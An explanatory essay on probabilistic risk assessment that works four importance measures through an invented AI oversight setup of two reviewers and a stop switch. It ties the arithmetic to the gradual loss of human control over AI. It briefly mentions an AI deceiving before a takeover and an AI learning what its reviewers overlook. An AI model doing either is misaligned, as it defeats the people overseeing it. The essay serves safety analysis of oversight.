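# Importance measures in probabilistic risk assessment and the cumulative loss of human control over AI

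## Fault trees, safeguards and the gradual removal of human oversight

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) models how combinations of failures lead to an accident and calculates how likely that accident is. Engineers apply it to nuclear power stations, spacecraft and chemical plants, where the worst accidents are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency by counting past cases. Analysts then use importance measures to rank the parts of the system by how much each one matters to the calculated risk. Four measures are in common use: Birnbaum importance, Fussell-Vesely importance, risk achievement worth and risk reduction worth.

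Importance measures are usually applied to parts such as pumps, valves and the people who operate them. Human oversight of an AI system also has parts, such as a reviewer who reads what the system proposes, a rule that some actions need a signature, and a switch that halts everything. An organisation can remove these one at a time over the years it runs the system. If people end up unable to stop the system, someone will want to know which removal did the most damage. An importance measure may be able to answer that question, depending on what it calculates, which in turn depends on the underlying model.

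### How a fault tree leads from failures to an accident

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines risk through three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* traces this definition to work that Kaplan and Garrick published in 1981. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the analyst first names the outcome to prevent, which for a reactor is damage to the fuel in the core. The analyst then lists the initiating events that could lead to it, such as a broken cooling pipe, and estimates how often each one happens. For each initiating event, the analyst identifies the combinations of further failures that would lead to core damage, such as a pump and a valve failing together, and adds up their probabilities. Multiplying that sum by the frequency of the initiating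 event gives the frequency of the outcome.

Early in the Apollo programme, the calculated chance of landing astronauts on the moon and bringing them home was so low that NASA avoided such figures until after the Challenger accident of 1986, according to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002). The nuclear industry took up PRA after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. In a remark that bears on oversight, the handbook's foreword adds that severe accidents can result from a combination of several likely, nearly harmless events, and that such combinations are often worse for safety than the single rare mishap people tend to worry about.

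Analysts find the combinations with a fault tree. The analyst starts from the top event, the single outcome whose probability the analyst wants to calculate, and works backwards through its causes in the smallest possible steps. If no water comes out of a tap, for example, the immediate cause is either a blockage in the tap or a lack of water reaching it. The analyst gets to a burst main in the street only after tracing the second possibility back through several more steps. The steps end at basic events, each of which is the failure or absence of one item and has its own probability in the model.

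Gates join the events. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs, and the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. In one of the handbook's examples, an electrical supply line loses power only if two fuel cells and a battery all fail, so an AND gate with three inputs represents the loss of power. Fault trees show redundancy this way because, when several items can each do the same job, the function is lost only when all of them have failed.

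Stamatelatos and colleagues caution that a fault tree covers only the failures the analyst judges realistic, not everything that could go wrong. They also note that each event in the tree either happens or does not, which makes partial failures, such as a valve that opens halfway, awkward to represent, and that the tree is valid for only one configuration of the system at one time. This last limitation matters a good deal for a system that loses its safeguards over several years.

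### An invented system with three safeguards

This example and its numbers are invented. A company runs an AI system that acts on its behalf and occasionally attempts something harmful. Two reviewers, A and B, look at every action before it takes effect, and either can raise the alarm. A stop mechanism, C, then halts the action. All three are safeguards, meaning people, rules or mechanisms that can prevent, detect or stop a harmful action.

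Each reviewer misses a harmful action with probability 0.1, and the stop mechanism fails with probability 0.001. The failures are independent, so knowing that A missed an action gives no hint as to whether B missed it as well. (Two reviewers who relied on the same misleading log would break this assumption.)

The top event is that a harmful action goes ahead. This happens if A and B both miss the action, because nobody then triggers the stop, or if C fails, because an alarm then has no effect. The tree therefore has an OR gate at the top. One input is the failure of C and the other is an AND gate that joins the two misses. If T stands for the top event and each letter for the failure of that safeguard, the whole tree is:

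T = (A and B) or C

The next step is to find the minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, but no longer do so if any one of them is removed. Three basic events give seven combinations to check. A miss by A or B alone does no harm, because the other is still watching. The two misses together let the action through, so {A,B} is a minimal cut set. A failure of C is enough by itself, so {C} is the other. The remaining combinations, {A,C}, {B,C} and {A,B,C}, are cut sets but not minimal ones, because each contains C and would still cause the top event without its other members.

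The same tree also shows what keeps the company safe. A path set is a set of safeguards whose working is enough to prevent the top event, so in a path set the letters stand for safeguards that work. Negating the tree gives:

not T = (not A and not C) or (not B and not C)

The minimal path sets are therefore {A,C} and {B,C}, each consisting of one reviewer who catches the action and a stop mechanism that responds. The pair {A,B} is not a path set, because even if both reviewers catch the action, they cannot stop it when the stop mechanism fails.

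The probability follows in three steps. Both reviewers miss the action with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so at least one catches it with probability 0.99. The stop mechanism works with probability 0.999. The safeguards prevent the harm only when both of these hold, so the probability that the action goes ahead is

P(T) = 1 − 0.99 × 0.999 = 0.01099

or about eleven in every thousand harmful actions attempted. Listing all eight possible states of the system confirms the figure.

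| Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Stop mechanism C | Probability | Harmful action goes ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| catches | catches | works | 0.80919 | no |
| misses | catches | works | 0.08991 | no |
| catches | misses | works | 0.08991 | no |
| misses | misses | works | 0.00999 | yes |
| catches | catches | fails | 0.00081 | yes |
| misses | catches | fails | 0.00009 | yes |
| catches | misses | fails | 0.00009 | yes |
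| misses | misses | fails | 0.00001 | yes |

The five "yes" rows add up to 0.01099.

Practitioners often use the rare-event approximation, which adds the probabilities of the minimal cut sets. Here that gives 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011, which is slightly too high because the sum counts the last row of the table twice, once under each cut set. Stamatelatos and colleagues regard the approximation as good when basic events have probabilities below 0.1, and they tell users to switch to a more accurate method when the cut sets become likely. That warning applies to lost oversight because an absent safeguard fails with certainty. With both reviewers gone, the approximation gives 1.001, which is impossible for a probability, so this example needs the exact formula.

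The figure of 0.01099 is also conditional on an attempt. In PRA, the attempt is the initiating event, and the tree does not show how often it occurs. If the AI system attempted 200 harmful actions a year, about two would go ahead.

Real numbers would be much harder to obtain. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) recommends coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, where historical data are scarce or missing. It also cautions that a modern AI system does not divide into components whose failure rates an analyst could combine. This second problem affects the example less, because its basic events are failures of the people and mechanisms around the AI system, so the tree does not have to represent the system's internal workings. But an AI system that learned what its reviewers tend to overlook would change their failure probabilities.

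### Why importance comes after the total

Analysts must solve a fault tree to calculate importance measures. Three of the four measures are relative to the present probability of the top event, so the analyst must calculate that probability first. The fourth, Birnbaum importance, requires solving the tree twice, once with the item failed and once with it working. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past fault trees, fewer than 20% of the basic events accounted for more than 90% of the top event's probability. An organisation that has calculated its total risk and found it too high can then use the ranking to decide where to spend money first.

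The list of minimal cut sets already gives a rough ranking of the components, but in the example the ranking depends on whether we consider the size of the cut sets or their probability. Engineers look first for cut sets with a single member, because one failure is then enough to cause an accident. By that standard, C is the weak point. But {A,B} is ten times as probable as {C}, so most of the risk comes from the reviewers. Rausand writes in *Component Importance*, a set of lecture slides, that a component's importance should depend on both its position in the system and its reliability. C has the more exposed position, but it is a hundred times less likely to fail than either reviewer. Measures that combine position and reliability into one number differ in how they weigh the two.

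### Removing a safeguard and weakening one

An oversight removal is a dated decision or change after which a human safeguard no longer works. In the model, the safeguard's failure probability becomes 1. Suppose that on 1 March the company drops the rule that A must see actions before they take effect. A may still work there and be very good at spotting harm, but now catches nothing. The probability that a harmful action goes ahead rises from 0.01099 to 1 − 0.9 × 0.999 = 0.1009.

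Suppose instead that the company keeps the rule but weakens A by tripling the number of actions it has to check in an hour, so that A misses three harmful actions in ten instead of one. A's failure probability rises to 0.3, both reviewers miss an action with probability 0.03, and the top event has a probability of 1 − 0.97 × 0.999 = 0.03097. A still either catches or misses each action, and only the probabilities have changed, so this isn't the kind of partial failure that fault trees handle badly.

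In practice, removing a safeguard and weakening it call for different evidence. A removed safeguard has a failure probability of 1 by definition, so there is nothing left to estimate about it. If the safeguard is only weakened, analysts have to estimate its new failure probability, and estimates of human error are uncertain. Stamatelatos and colleagues note that analysts often rely on expert opinion for these estimates, or enter a deliberately high value to see whether the total changes.

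The two can be hard to tell apart. A reviewer under enough pressure may end up approving everything within seconds. This effectively removes the review, although no one decided to remove it and the records may not show when it happened.

The NRC already uses plant models in a similar way, to assess how safety changes when equipment fails or staff take it out of service for maintenance. After maintenance, the plant normally returns to the configuration that the analysts modelled. A company that has dropped a review rule, however, may never bring it back, so its next decision would apply to a system that has already changed. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) stress in *Fault Tree Handbook*, the NRC's original manual on the technique, that a system changes whenever one of its parts does, for example by failing. In their example, a four-engined aircraft with one engine out is a new system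 with new landing characteristics, and with two engines out it could be any of six different systems, depending on which two have failed. Each removal of oversight likewise produces a new system with its own fault tree, and an importance measure calculated on one tree may not hold for the next.

### Gradual disempowerment and the question of what mattered most

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through many small steps rather than a single takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* as an alternative to the more familiar scenario in which an AI system, perhaps after a period of deception, abruptly tries to seize a decisive advantage. Gradual disempowerment requires no sudden jump in capability and no coordinated bid for power. AI takes over more and more of the work and decisions on which economies, cultures and states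 depend, under competitive pressure among other causes, until people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues write about whole societies, so a company that cuts back its own reviews is at most a small part of what they describe. They do consider such companies, however, and expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to firms that give it up.

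After an abrupt AI takeover, investigators could reconstruct the day it happened and ask which safeguards failed. If people instead lost control gradually, by removing many safeguards, investigators would have to work out which removals mattered most. The decisions might be years apart, and most would have seemed tolerable at the time.

Stamatelatos and colleagues list diagnosis among the uses of fault trees, which can help find the likely causes of a top event that has already occurred. That kind of diagnosis starts from an accident and looks for the failures behind it, whereas the investigators here already know that the safeguards are gone and when each was removed, and want to rank the decisions that removed them. The example represents only part of this problem, because its top event is one harmful action that people should have stopped, which is much narrower than the loss of control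 as a whole. It is still enough to test the measures, since A and B back each other up and C has no backup.

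## What each of the four measures calculates

Analysts solve the fault tree twice for each item, once with the item certain to fail and once with it certain to work. This gives two risks in addition to the present risk. Birnbaum importance, risk achievement worth (RAW) and risk reduction worth (RRW) each compare two of these three risks. Analysts calculate Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) from the minimal cut sets instead.

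In the invented system, the present risk is 0.01099. If reviewer A is certain to miss a harmful action, the risk is 0.1009, the same as after the company dropped A's review. If A is certain to catch the action, it can get through only if C fails, so the risk is 0.001. If C is certain to fail, the risk is 1. If C is certain to work, the action goes ahead only when both reviewers miss it, so the risk is 0.01.

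| Safeguard | Risk if it fails | Present risk | Risk if it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 0.1009 | 0.01099 | 0.001 |
| Reviewer B | 0.1009 | 0.01099 | 0.001 |
| Stop mechanism C | 1 | 0.01099 | 0.01 |

B has the same failure probability as A and the same place in the tree, so everything below about A also holds for B.

### Birnbaum importance

Birnbaum importance is the risk if the item fails minus the risk if it works:

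Birnbaum(A) = 0.1009 − 0.001 = 0.0999

Birnbaum(C) = 1 − 0.01 = 0.99

The mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed this measure in 1969. Lambert (1975), in *Fault Trees for Decision Making in Systems Analysis*, a doctoral thesis that surveys the early measures, defines it as the rate at which the system's reliability improves as the component's reliability improves. The difference between the two risks equals this rate because, when failures are independent, the risk plotted against one item's failure probability is a straight line. Multiplying the Birnbaum importance by a change in the failure probability therefore gives the change in risk. When the company overloaded A and its failure probability rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the risk rose by 0.0999 × 0.2 = 0.01998, to 0.03097. Solving the whole tree again gave the same figure.

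Birnbaum importance is also the probability that the item is critical, meaning that the other items are in a state where the top event occurs if and only if this item fails. Reviewer A is critical when B misses the action and C works, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.999 = 0.0999. C is critical unless both reviewers miss the action, so its Birnbaum importance is 0.99.

An analyst can calculate a rough version of this measure without any failure probabilities, so a company could use it even if it had no credible figures for its reviewers. One of Lambert's examples has the same structure as the invented system, with one event that is sufficient by itself and two that must occur together. For each event, the other two can be in four combinations of states. The event that is sufficient by itself is critical in three of them, and each of the paired events is critical in only one. Birnbaum called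 this count structural importance. By that count, C is three times as important as A. By the full measure, it is about ten times as important, because the reviewers are usually right and C is therefore nearly always critical.

Birnbaum importance is useful for finding out how much the risk depends on an item, regardless of the item's own failure probability. Rausand suggests starting with rough estimates, calculating the measure, and then spending most of the time getting better data for the items that score highest. In the example, an error of 0.001 in C's failure probability changes the calculated risk by 0.00099, while the same error for A changes it by 0.0001.

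The measure can be read as a slope or as a probability only under certain conditions. Rausand warns that the slope cannot be used when components depend on one another, as with common-cause failures, although analysts sometimes still calculate the difference between the two risks. Borgonovo (2022), in *Reliability Importance Measures*, adds that the slope can be negative in a system where an item's failure sometimes prevents the top event, and then it no longer equals the probability that the item is critical. Neither problem arises here, since the three failures are independent and none of them ever prevents the top event.

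### Fussell-Vesely importance

FV is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the item occurs, divided by the probability of the top event. A belongs to one minimal cut set, {A,B}, and C forms one alone:

FV(A) = 0.01 / 0.01099 = 0.910

FV(C) = 0.001 / 0.01099 = 0.091

So if a harmful action has gone ahead, there is a 91% chance that both reviewers missed it and a 9.1% chance that the stop mechanism failed. B also has an FV of 0.910, because the cut set {A,B} counts in full for each of its members. The three values therefore add up to about 1.91, so they are not shares of a whole.

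Lambert credits the idea to William Vesely, then at the NRC, and to J. B. Fussell, who later described it. Fussell (1975), in *How to Hand-Calculate System Reliability and Safety Characteristics*, gave a simple method for calculating a system's reliability and the importance of its components by hand. The method overestimates system failure, usually very slightly. FV suits hand calculation because the analyst needs only the minimal cut sets and their probabilities.

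Lambert also wanted the measure because it includes components that contribute to a failure without being critical to it. When engineers find a system down, two or more cut sets may have occurred at once, so repairing one failed component may not restore the system. Suppose that both reviewers miss an action on a day when the stop mechanism is also broken. The action would have gone ahead even if A had caught it, but FV still counts A's miss because it was part of a set of failures that was enough to cause the harm. FV therefore suits someone who is investigating an accident and wants to know which items probably contributed to it.

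### Risk achievement worth and risk reduction worth

The other two measures come from a study of nuclear reactors, *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983). Its purpose was to evaluate the containment, the structure that keeps radioactive material in, and a plant's other safety functions. The measures were intended to separate a feature's importance in reducing the risk further, which RRW measures, from its importance in keeping the risk where it is, which RAW measures. RRW is meant for choosing which features to improve, and RAW for choosing where to concentrate maintenance and reliability assurance, the work of making sure that equipment stays as reliable as the analysis assumes.

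RAW is the risk with the item failed, divided by the present risk:

RAW(A) = 0.1009 / 0.01099 = 9.18

RAW(C) = 1 / 0.01099 = 91.0

RRW is the present risk, divided by the risk with the item never failing:

RRW(A) = 0.01099 / 0.001 = 10.99

RRW(C) = 0.01099 / 0.01 = 1.10

The stop mechanism illustrates why Vesely and colleagues wanted two measures. It already works 999 times in 1,000, so even a perfect replacement would reduce the risk by only about 9%. But if it broke down, every attempted harmful action would go ahead, so it still needs careful maintenance.

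Both worths equal 1 when the item makes no difference, and in a system like this one neither can be lower. RRW can also be undefined. If C never failed, the reviewer would catch everything and the risk would be zero, so calculating RRW would mean dividing by zero. Rausand shows that this happens in any system whose components are all in parallel, where one working component is enough.

According to Borgonovo and Smith's *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth* (2012), RAW is one of the most widely used importance measures. For decisions that draw on PRA, analysts commonly use it with FV and only occasionally use Birnbaum importance, according to the NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*. Analysts traditionally use single best estimates for both the numerator and the denominator of RAW. Borgonovo and Smith cite earlier research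 in which the ranking shifted noticeably once analysts allowed for uncertainty in the estimates. This is a concern for anyone who has to guess how often a human reviewer misses something.

Published values can also differ because people define the worths differently. Rausand gives a version of RAW that subtracts 1 from the ratio, which would make A's value 8.18, but notes that most sources leave the subtraction out. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024), in *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches*, use the name "risk increase factor" for RAW, and their "risk decrease factor" is RRW turned upside down, so that A would score 0.091 instead of 10.99. (PSA, probabilistic safety assessment, is another name for PRA.)

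*Importance Measures from Complex Reliability Simulations* (Borgonovo and Smith, 2025) notes that the 1983 study also expressed both worths as differences. In that form, losing A adds 0.1009 − 0.01099 = 0.08991 to the risk, and perfecting A removes 0.01099 − 0.001 = 0.00999. The two differences must add up to A's Birnbaum importance, 0.0999, because that is the risk when A always fails minus the risk when A always works, and the present risk divides that range into the two differences.

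Software can introduce a further small error. Laitonen and Niemelä note in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* that some PRA programs calculate RAW by setting the item's failure probability to 1 without then simplifying the list of minimal cut sets. In the example, the cut set {A,B} is superfluous once C has certainly failed. A program that kept it and added up the cut set probabilities would get a risk of 1.01, and a RAW for C of 1.01 / 0.011 = 91.8 instead of 91.0.

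### How the measures convert into one another

Laitonen and Niemelä, who work at the Finnish nuclear regulator, write the risk as a straight line in one item's failure probability. With q for that probability, the line is:

risk = a × q + b

The risk is b if the item works (q = 0) and a + b if it fails (q = 1). The slope, a, is the difference between these two risks, called the Birnbaum importance. The line is 0.0999q + 0.001 for reviewer A and 0.99q + 0.01 for C, the stop mechanism. Setting q to 0.1 for A or 0.001 for C gives the present risk of 0.01099.

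The two worths then become:

RAW = (a + b) / (aq + b)

RRW = (aq + b) / b

One more quantity helps to connect them. Fractional contribution is the share of the present risk that vanishes if the item never fails. The present risk is aq + b and b would remain, so the part that vanishes is aq:

fractional contribution = aq / (aq + b)

Lambert and Rausand call the same quantity criticality importance, and write it as the Birnbaum importance times q, divided by the present risk.

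Its relation to RRW takes one step. The part that vanishes, divided by the whole, is 1 minus the part that remains, divided by the whole. The part that remains, b / (aq + b), is RRW turned upside down, and therefore:

fractional contribution = 1 − 1/RRW

For reviewer A this gives 1 − 1/10.99 = 0.909. Calculating it directly from the slope gives 0.0999 × 0.1 / 0.01099, which is also 0.909.

RAW takes slightly longer. The risk with the item failed, a + b, equals the present risk plus whatever is still to come as q rises to 1, which is a × (1 − q). Dividing by the present risk gives:

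RAW = 1 + a(1 − q) / (aq + b)

Since a(1 − q) is the same as aq × (1/q − 1), the fraction contains the fractional contribution:

RAW = 1 + fractional contribution × (1/q − 1)

With A's failure probability of 0.1, the bracket equals 9, and RAW is 1 + 0.909 × 9 = 9.18, as before. For C, the bracket equals 999, so its RAW is roughly ten times A's even though its fractional contribution is about a tenth of A's.

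Nobody can calculate FV or RAW without the item's failure probability, and once that is known, a version of this formula that uses FV gives either measure from the other. Several earlier papers had said that the two had no direct relation, and analysts often report both as though each added something. Because of this relation, Laitonen and Niemelä would rather report Birnbaum importance and the failure probability, which can vary independently. That seems right for an organisation thinking about its safeguards, since it can reduce the two numbers in different ways. The company can lower A's failure probability by giving A more time for each action, and A's Birnbaum importance by improving B.

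### Where the item's own failure probability enters

The measures also depend on q in different ways. Birnbaum importance is the slope a, which does not contain q, so it stays the same however reliable the item is. In RAW, the numerator is the risk if the item has failed, and q appears only in the denominator, which is the present risk. RAW therefore falls as the item becomes less reliable. FV and RRW both have q in the numerator, so they rise instead.

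Tripling the failure probability of one safeguard at a time makes the difference visible.

| Measure | A at 0.1 | A at 0.3 | C at 0.001 | C at 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum | 0.0999 | 0.0999 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| RAW | 9.18 | 3.26 | 91.0 | 77.1 |
| FV | 0.910 | 0.969 | 0.091 | 0.231 |
| RRW | 10.99 | 30.97 | 1.10 | 1.30 |

Laitonen and Niemelä describe RAW as almost independent of the item's failure probability, and FV as proportional to it when the item adds little to the total. C fits this description fairly well. Its RAW falls by 15%, and its FV rises to about two and a half times its earlier value. A does not fit, because most of the risk already involves the reviewers failing. Its RAW falls by almost two thirds, and its FV is so close to 1 that it can hardly rise. An overloaded reviewer therefore looks less important by RAW than a careful one, because assuming that the reviewer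 fails adds less to the risk.

In an example from Borgonovo and Smith (2025), two redundant lines each contain a pump and a valve. Over 24 hours, each pump fails with probability 0.069 and each valve with probability 0.047. All four components have a RAW of 8.84, because a line fails if either its pump or its valve fails. FV is 0.61 for each pump and 0.41 for each valve, about the same ratio as their failure probabilities.

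Changes elsewhere in the system also affect the three measures that are relative to the present risk, so a high RAW may mean only that the rest of the system has become very reliable. Laitonen and Niemelä start with a pipeline that has one pump and one valve, then add a second pump and valve in parallel, which lowers the system's failure probability from 0.0101 to 0.0000211. The pipe itself is unchanged and its Birnbaum importance stays at 1.00, but its RAW rises from 98.9 to 47,400. Similarly, if the company trained both reviewers until each missed only one harmful action in a hundred, the RAW of the stop mechanism, C, would rise from 91 to about 909, although C's own reliability would not change.

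### Fussell-Vesely importance and fractional contribution

For reviewer A, FV is 0.910 and the fractional contribution is 0.909. Bäckström and colleagues, who work for the company behind the PRA program RiskSpectrum, report that people use the two measures interchangeably and that some publications call fractional contribution "Fussell-Vesely". But the two are defined differently, and one can see when the difference matters only by calculating both.

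In the invented system, FV and fractional contribution differ only because of the state in which A, B and C all fail, which has a probability of 0.00001. FV includes this state for A because the cut set {A,B} has occurred, while fractional contribution leaves it out because a perfect A would not have prevented the harm while C was broken. Under the rare-event approximation, which ignores overlap between cut sets, the two definitions give the same result, which for A is 0.01 / 0.011 = 0.909.

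Bäckström and colleagues use a system that fails when any two of its three items fail, so its minimal cut sets are {A,B}, {B,C} and {A,C}. If each item fails with probability 0.001, their formulas give an FV of 0.6668 and a fractional contribution of 0.6664. At 0.1 the values are 0.679 and 0.643, and at 0.5 they are 0.75 and 0.50. The gap between the two measures grows as failures become more common, as they do in a system that has been losing its safeguards.

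Bäckström and colleagues conclude that analysts should set priorities by fractional contribution and keep FV as a quick approximation. They argue mainly that fractional contribution is exactly the proportion by which risk rises if an item's failure probability doubles, and by which it falls if the item never fails. In the running example, doubling A's failure probability to 0.2 raises the risk from 0.01099 to 0.02098, an increase of 90.9%, which equals A's fractional contribution. They also note that fractional contribution extends easily to groups of items, whereas analysts usually calculate FV for single events. RiskSpectrum sells software that does the more exact calculation, so its staff have an interest in the conclusion, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that interest.

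They go too far, though, if they conclude that FV is only a flawed way of measuring fractional contribution. Someone deciding whether to change A can ignore the state in which everything fails at once, because changing A would not help in that state, but it may matter a great deal to someone investigating an accident that A was part of a sufficient set of failures. This was Lambert's reason for separating contribution from criticality.

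The conversion formulas above are exact only for fractional contribution. Using FV instead gives C a RAW of 1 + 0.091 × 999 = 91.9, about 1% too high.

Borgonovo and Smith (2025) use a third definition of FV, the probability that the item has failed given that the system has failed. For A, this gives 0.918, because it also includes cases where A missed the action but B caught it and the stop mechanism then failed, so A's miss played no part in the system's failure. In their example of pumps and valves, this definition happens to give the same values as the one based on cut sets. Someone comparing FV values from two studies should still check which definition each study used.

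### Removing a safeguard or improving one

RAW is the measure to use when someone proposes removing a safeguard. Removal sets the safeguard's failure probability to 1, and the numerator of RAW is the risk under that same condition, so RAW measures the effect of the proposed change. Rausand also recommends RAW for components or features that someone takes out of a system. If the company drops A's review, the risk is multiplied by 9.18, rising from 11 to about 101 in every thousand harmful actions attempted. The company should look at the new risk as well as the multiple, since the same multiple of a tiny risk might be acceptable. The calculation assumes that B and C are still in place.

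RRW is the appropriate measure for a proposal to improve a safeguard, and Rausand describes it as useful for bounding the benefit. Training for A can reduce the risk by at most a factor of 10.99, and engineering on C can reduce it by at most a factor of 1.10. Because real improvements fall short of perfection, Rausand also describes a version that replaces the perfect component with the best one realistically available. The risk is linear in q, so the effect of a partial improvement is easy to calculate from the fractional contribution. Halving A's failure probability removes half of A's 90.9%, or about 45% of the risk, while halving C's removes only 4.5%.

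Using RRW instead of RAW to decide which safeguard to cut could be disastrous. A manager might see that C, the stop mechanism, has an RRW of only 1.10, conclude that it contributes almost nothing, and switch it off. Every harmful action the AI system attempted would then go ahead, even if both reviewers caught it.

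## Why the measures disagree about redundant safeguards

The four measures differ on which safeguard in the invented system matters most. FV and RRW rank reviewer A above the stop mechanism, C, while Birnbaum importance and RAW rank C above A. The gap between A and C is about tenfold under each measure.

| Measure | Reviewer A | Stop mechanism C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| FV | 0.910 | 0.091 | A |
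| RRW | 10.99 | 1.10 | A |
| Birnbaum | 0.0999 | 0.99 | C |
| RAW | 9.18 | 91.0 | C |

Safeguard A misses one harmful action in ten, but B catches most of those. C fails only once in a thousand attempts but has no backup. Birnbaum importance and RAW rank safeguards by how poorly the system performs without them. They rank C above A because B still catches nine harmful actions in ten without A, while every one goes ahead without C. FV and RRW also account for how often each safeguard fails, and they rank A above C because A fails a hundred times as often.

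A's Birnbaum importance is about a tenth of C's, but A's failure probability is a hundred times C's. Fractional contribution is proportional to the product of the two, so A's is about ten times C's. Fractional contribution is close to FV here.

A comes first on FV and RRW only because the two reviewers both miss the same action more often (0.01) than C fails (0.001), so redundancy alone does not reverse the ranking. If the company trained the reviewers until each missed 3% of actions, the probability of both missing the same one would be 0.0009, and C would come first on all four measures.

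The same reversal occurs in the pipeline that Laitonen and Niemelä analysed, once it has a second pump and valve. The original pump then has a backup but fails a thousand times as often as the pipe, which has none. The pump has a higher FV than the pipe (0.521 against 0.474) but a much lower RAW (52.6 against 47,400). Laitonen and Niemelä caution against concluding that the pipe is the most important part, because Birnbaum importance times failure probability is about the same for the pipe and for each of the pumps.

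The measures can also disagree about two safeguards that back each other up. *Deciding with Thresholds* (Borgonovo and Cillo, 2017) compares two components of unequal reliability. If either component can do the job alone, RAW ranks the more reliable one higher and RRW ranks them equally. If the system needs both, RRW ranks the less reliable one higher and RAW ranks them equally.

Suppose again that A is overloaded and misses three actions in ten, while B still misses one in ten. RRW is 30.97 for both, because perfecting either reviewer leaves only the risk from C. FV is 0.969 for both, since they belong to the same cut set. *Fussell-Vesely Importance*, from a PTC software manual, describes such equal values for events under an AND gate as uninformative. But RAW is 3.26 for A and 9.71 for B, because losing B would leave the company with only the worse reviewer. A company that had to drop one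 of the two reviews should therefore look at RAW.

### Why Fussell-Vesely values are not shares

The FV values of A, B and C add up to 1.91 instead of 1 because the cut set {A,B} counts in full for both reviewers. When each item belongs to only one cut set, as here, the total is roughly the average number of items in a cut set, with each cut set weighted by its probability. Most of the risk comes from the pair {A,B}, so the total is close to 2.

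Treating the values as shares of the risk overstates the benefit of improving both reviewers. Perfecting A, B or both removes the same 90.9% of the risk, because one perfect reviewer already prevents everything except a failure of C. Partial improvements overlap as well. Halving one reviewer's failure probability removes about 45% of the risk, but halving both removes 68%, less than the 91% expected from adding the two separate reductions.

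### What happens when both reviewers go

Adding up the effects of separate removals gives the opposite error. Removing A alone adds 0.08991 to the risk, and so does removing B alone, for a total of about 0.18. Removing both would add 0.989, because every attempted harmful action would get through.

RAW for a group is the risk with all its members failed, divided by the present risk:

RAW(A and B) = 1 / 0.01099 = 91.0

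Each reviewer alone has a RAW of 9.18. The sum of the two values is 18.4 and their product is 84.3, and neither equals the RAW of the pair. The product comes close only because C adds so little to the present risk. If C failed once in a hundred attempts instead of once in a thousand, each reviewer would have a RAW of 5.48, which gives a product of 30, but the pair's RAW would be 50. For A and C together, the product is 835, far above the correct value of 91, because losing C alone lets everything through.

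The two reviewers together have the same RAW as C alone. The company depends on having at least one reviewer as much as it depends on C, although neither reviewer's own RAW shows this.

An analyst therefore has to solve the tree again for each group of safeguards that someone might remove. Haskin, Huang and colleagues (1994) extended three importance measures to groups of events. Three safeguards form only seven groups, counting single safeguards, but twenty form more than a million, so the analyst has to choose which groups to examine. A group's RAW also does not determine how to divide the joint effect among its members.

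### Warnings from nuclear analysts and regulators

Cheok, Parry and Sherry (1998), in *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications*, concluded that the importance of a group of components has no simple relationship to the importance of each component alone. They argued that some common measures therefore do not realistically show how the total risk responds when a parameter changes. One parameter, such as the failure rate of a type of pump, may affect many components at once.

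The reviewers' workload is a parameter of this kind. When the company tripled A's workload, the risk rose by 0.01998. If it tripled both reviewers' workloads, so that each missed three actions in ten, the risk would rise by 0.07992, to 0.09091. That increase is twice the sum of the increases from tripling each reviewer's workload alone.

In February 2000, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote to the agency's chairman about using importance measures to sort plant equipment into categories, which would help decide which special requirements applied to each item. The committee considered the definition of importance somewhat arbitrary, and it warned that a group of items could be significant even if no single item in it was. It also warned that an incomplete assessment of human performance would distort the measures. This is a particular concern when the safeguards are people.

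The committee cited one set of thresholds then in use, which classed an item as highly significant if its FV was above 0.1, if its RAW was above 100, or if its FV was above 0.005 and its RAW was above 2. Other applications used different numbers. According to the committee, no one knew how these choices related to the frequency of core damage or of large early releases of radioactive material.

All three safeguards in the invented system are highly significant by these thresholds. Suppose the company adds two more reviewers who are as good as A and B and whose misses are independent. The probability that all four miss a harmful action is then 0.0001, and the total risk falls to 0.0011. Each reviewer has an FV of 0.091 and a RAW of 1.82, so none of them is highly significant. But if the company dropped all four reviews for this reason, every harmful action would go ahead, which is why the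 four reviewers as a group have a RAW of 909.

The result is also sensitive to small errors. If each of the four reviewers missed 12% of actions instead of 10%, their FV would be 0.17 and all four would be highly significant. *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model* (2008) proposes calculating the probability that an item belongs in a category, given the uncertainty in its data. It also recommends that when a change affects identical components, analysts model the change through the parameter the components share, because an error in that parameter affects them all.

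The NRC gave similar warnings in Appendix A of Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2002), which covers changes to the terms of a plant's licence. The 2011 revision kept the appendix with little change. The NRC considered it most appropriate to put the proposed change into the model and recalculate the risk, but it accepted importance measures as an alternative when no one could estimate how a change would affect the equipment.

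The appendix raises the same concern as the committee, that analysts who measure items one at a time can dismiss every member of an important group. It adds that no measures for groups were widely accepted. If a plant operator relied on thresholds for single components, the NRC wanted those thresholds to allow for changing every component in the category at once. By that standard, the company would have to calculate the effect of dropping all four reviews together before treating any of them as dispensable.

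The NRC also wanted thresholds to depend on the plant's present risk. A RAW of 2 means that losing the item would double the risk, which is an increase of 0.011 in the system with two reviewers and 0.0011 in the system with four. A fixed threshold therefore allows a larger increase in the more dangerous system.

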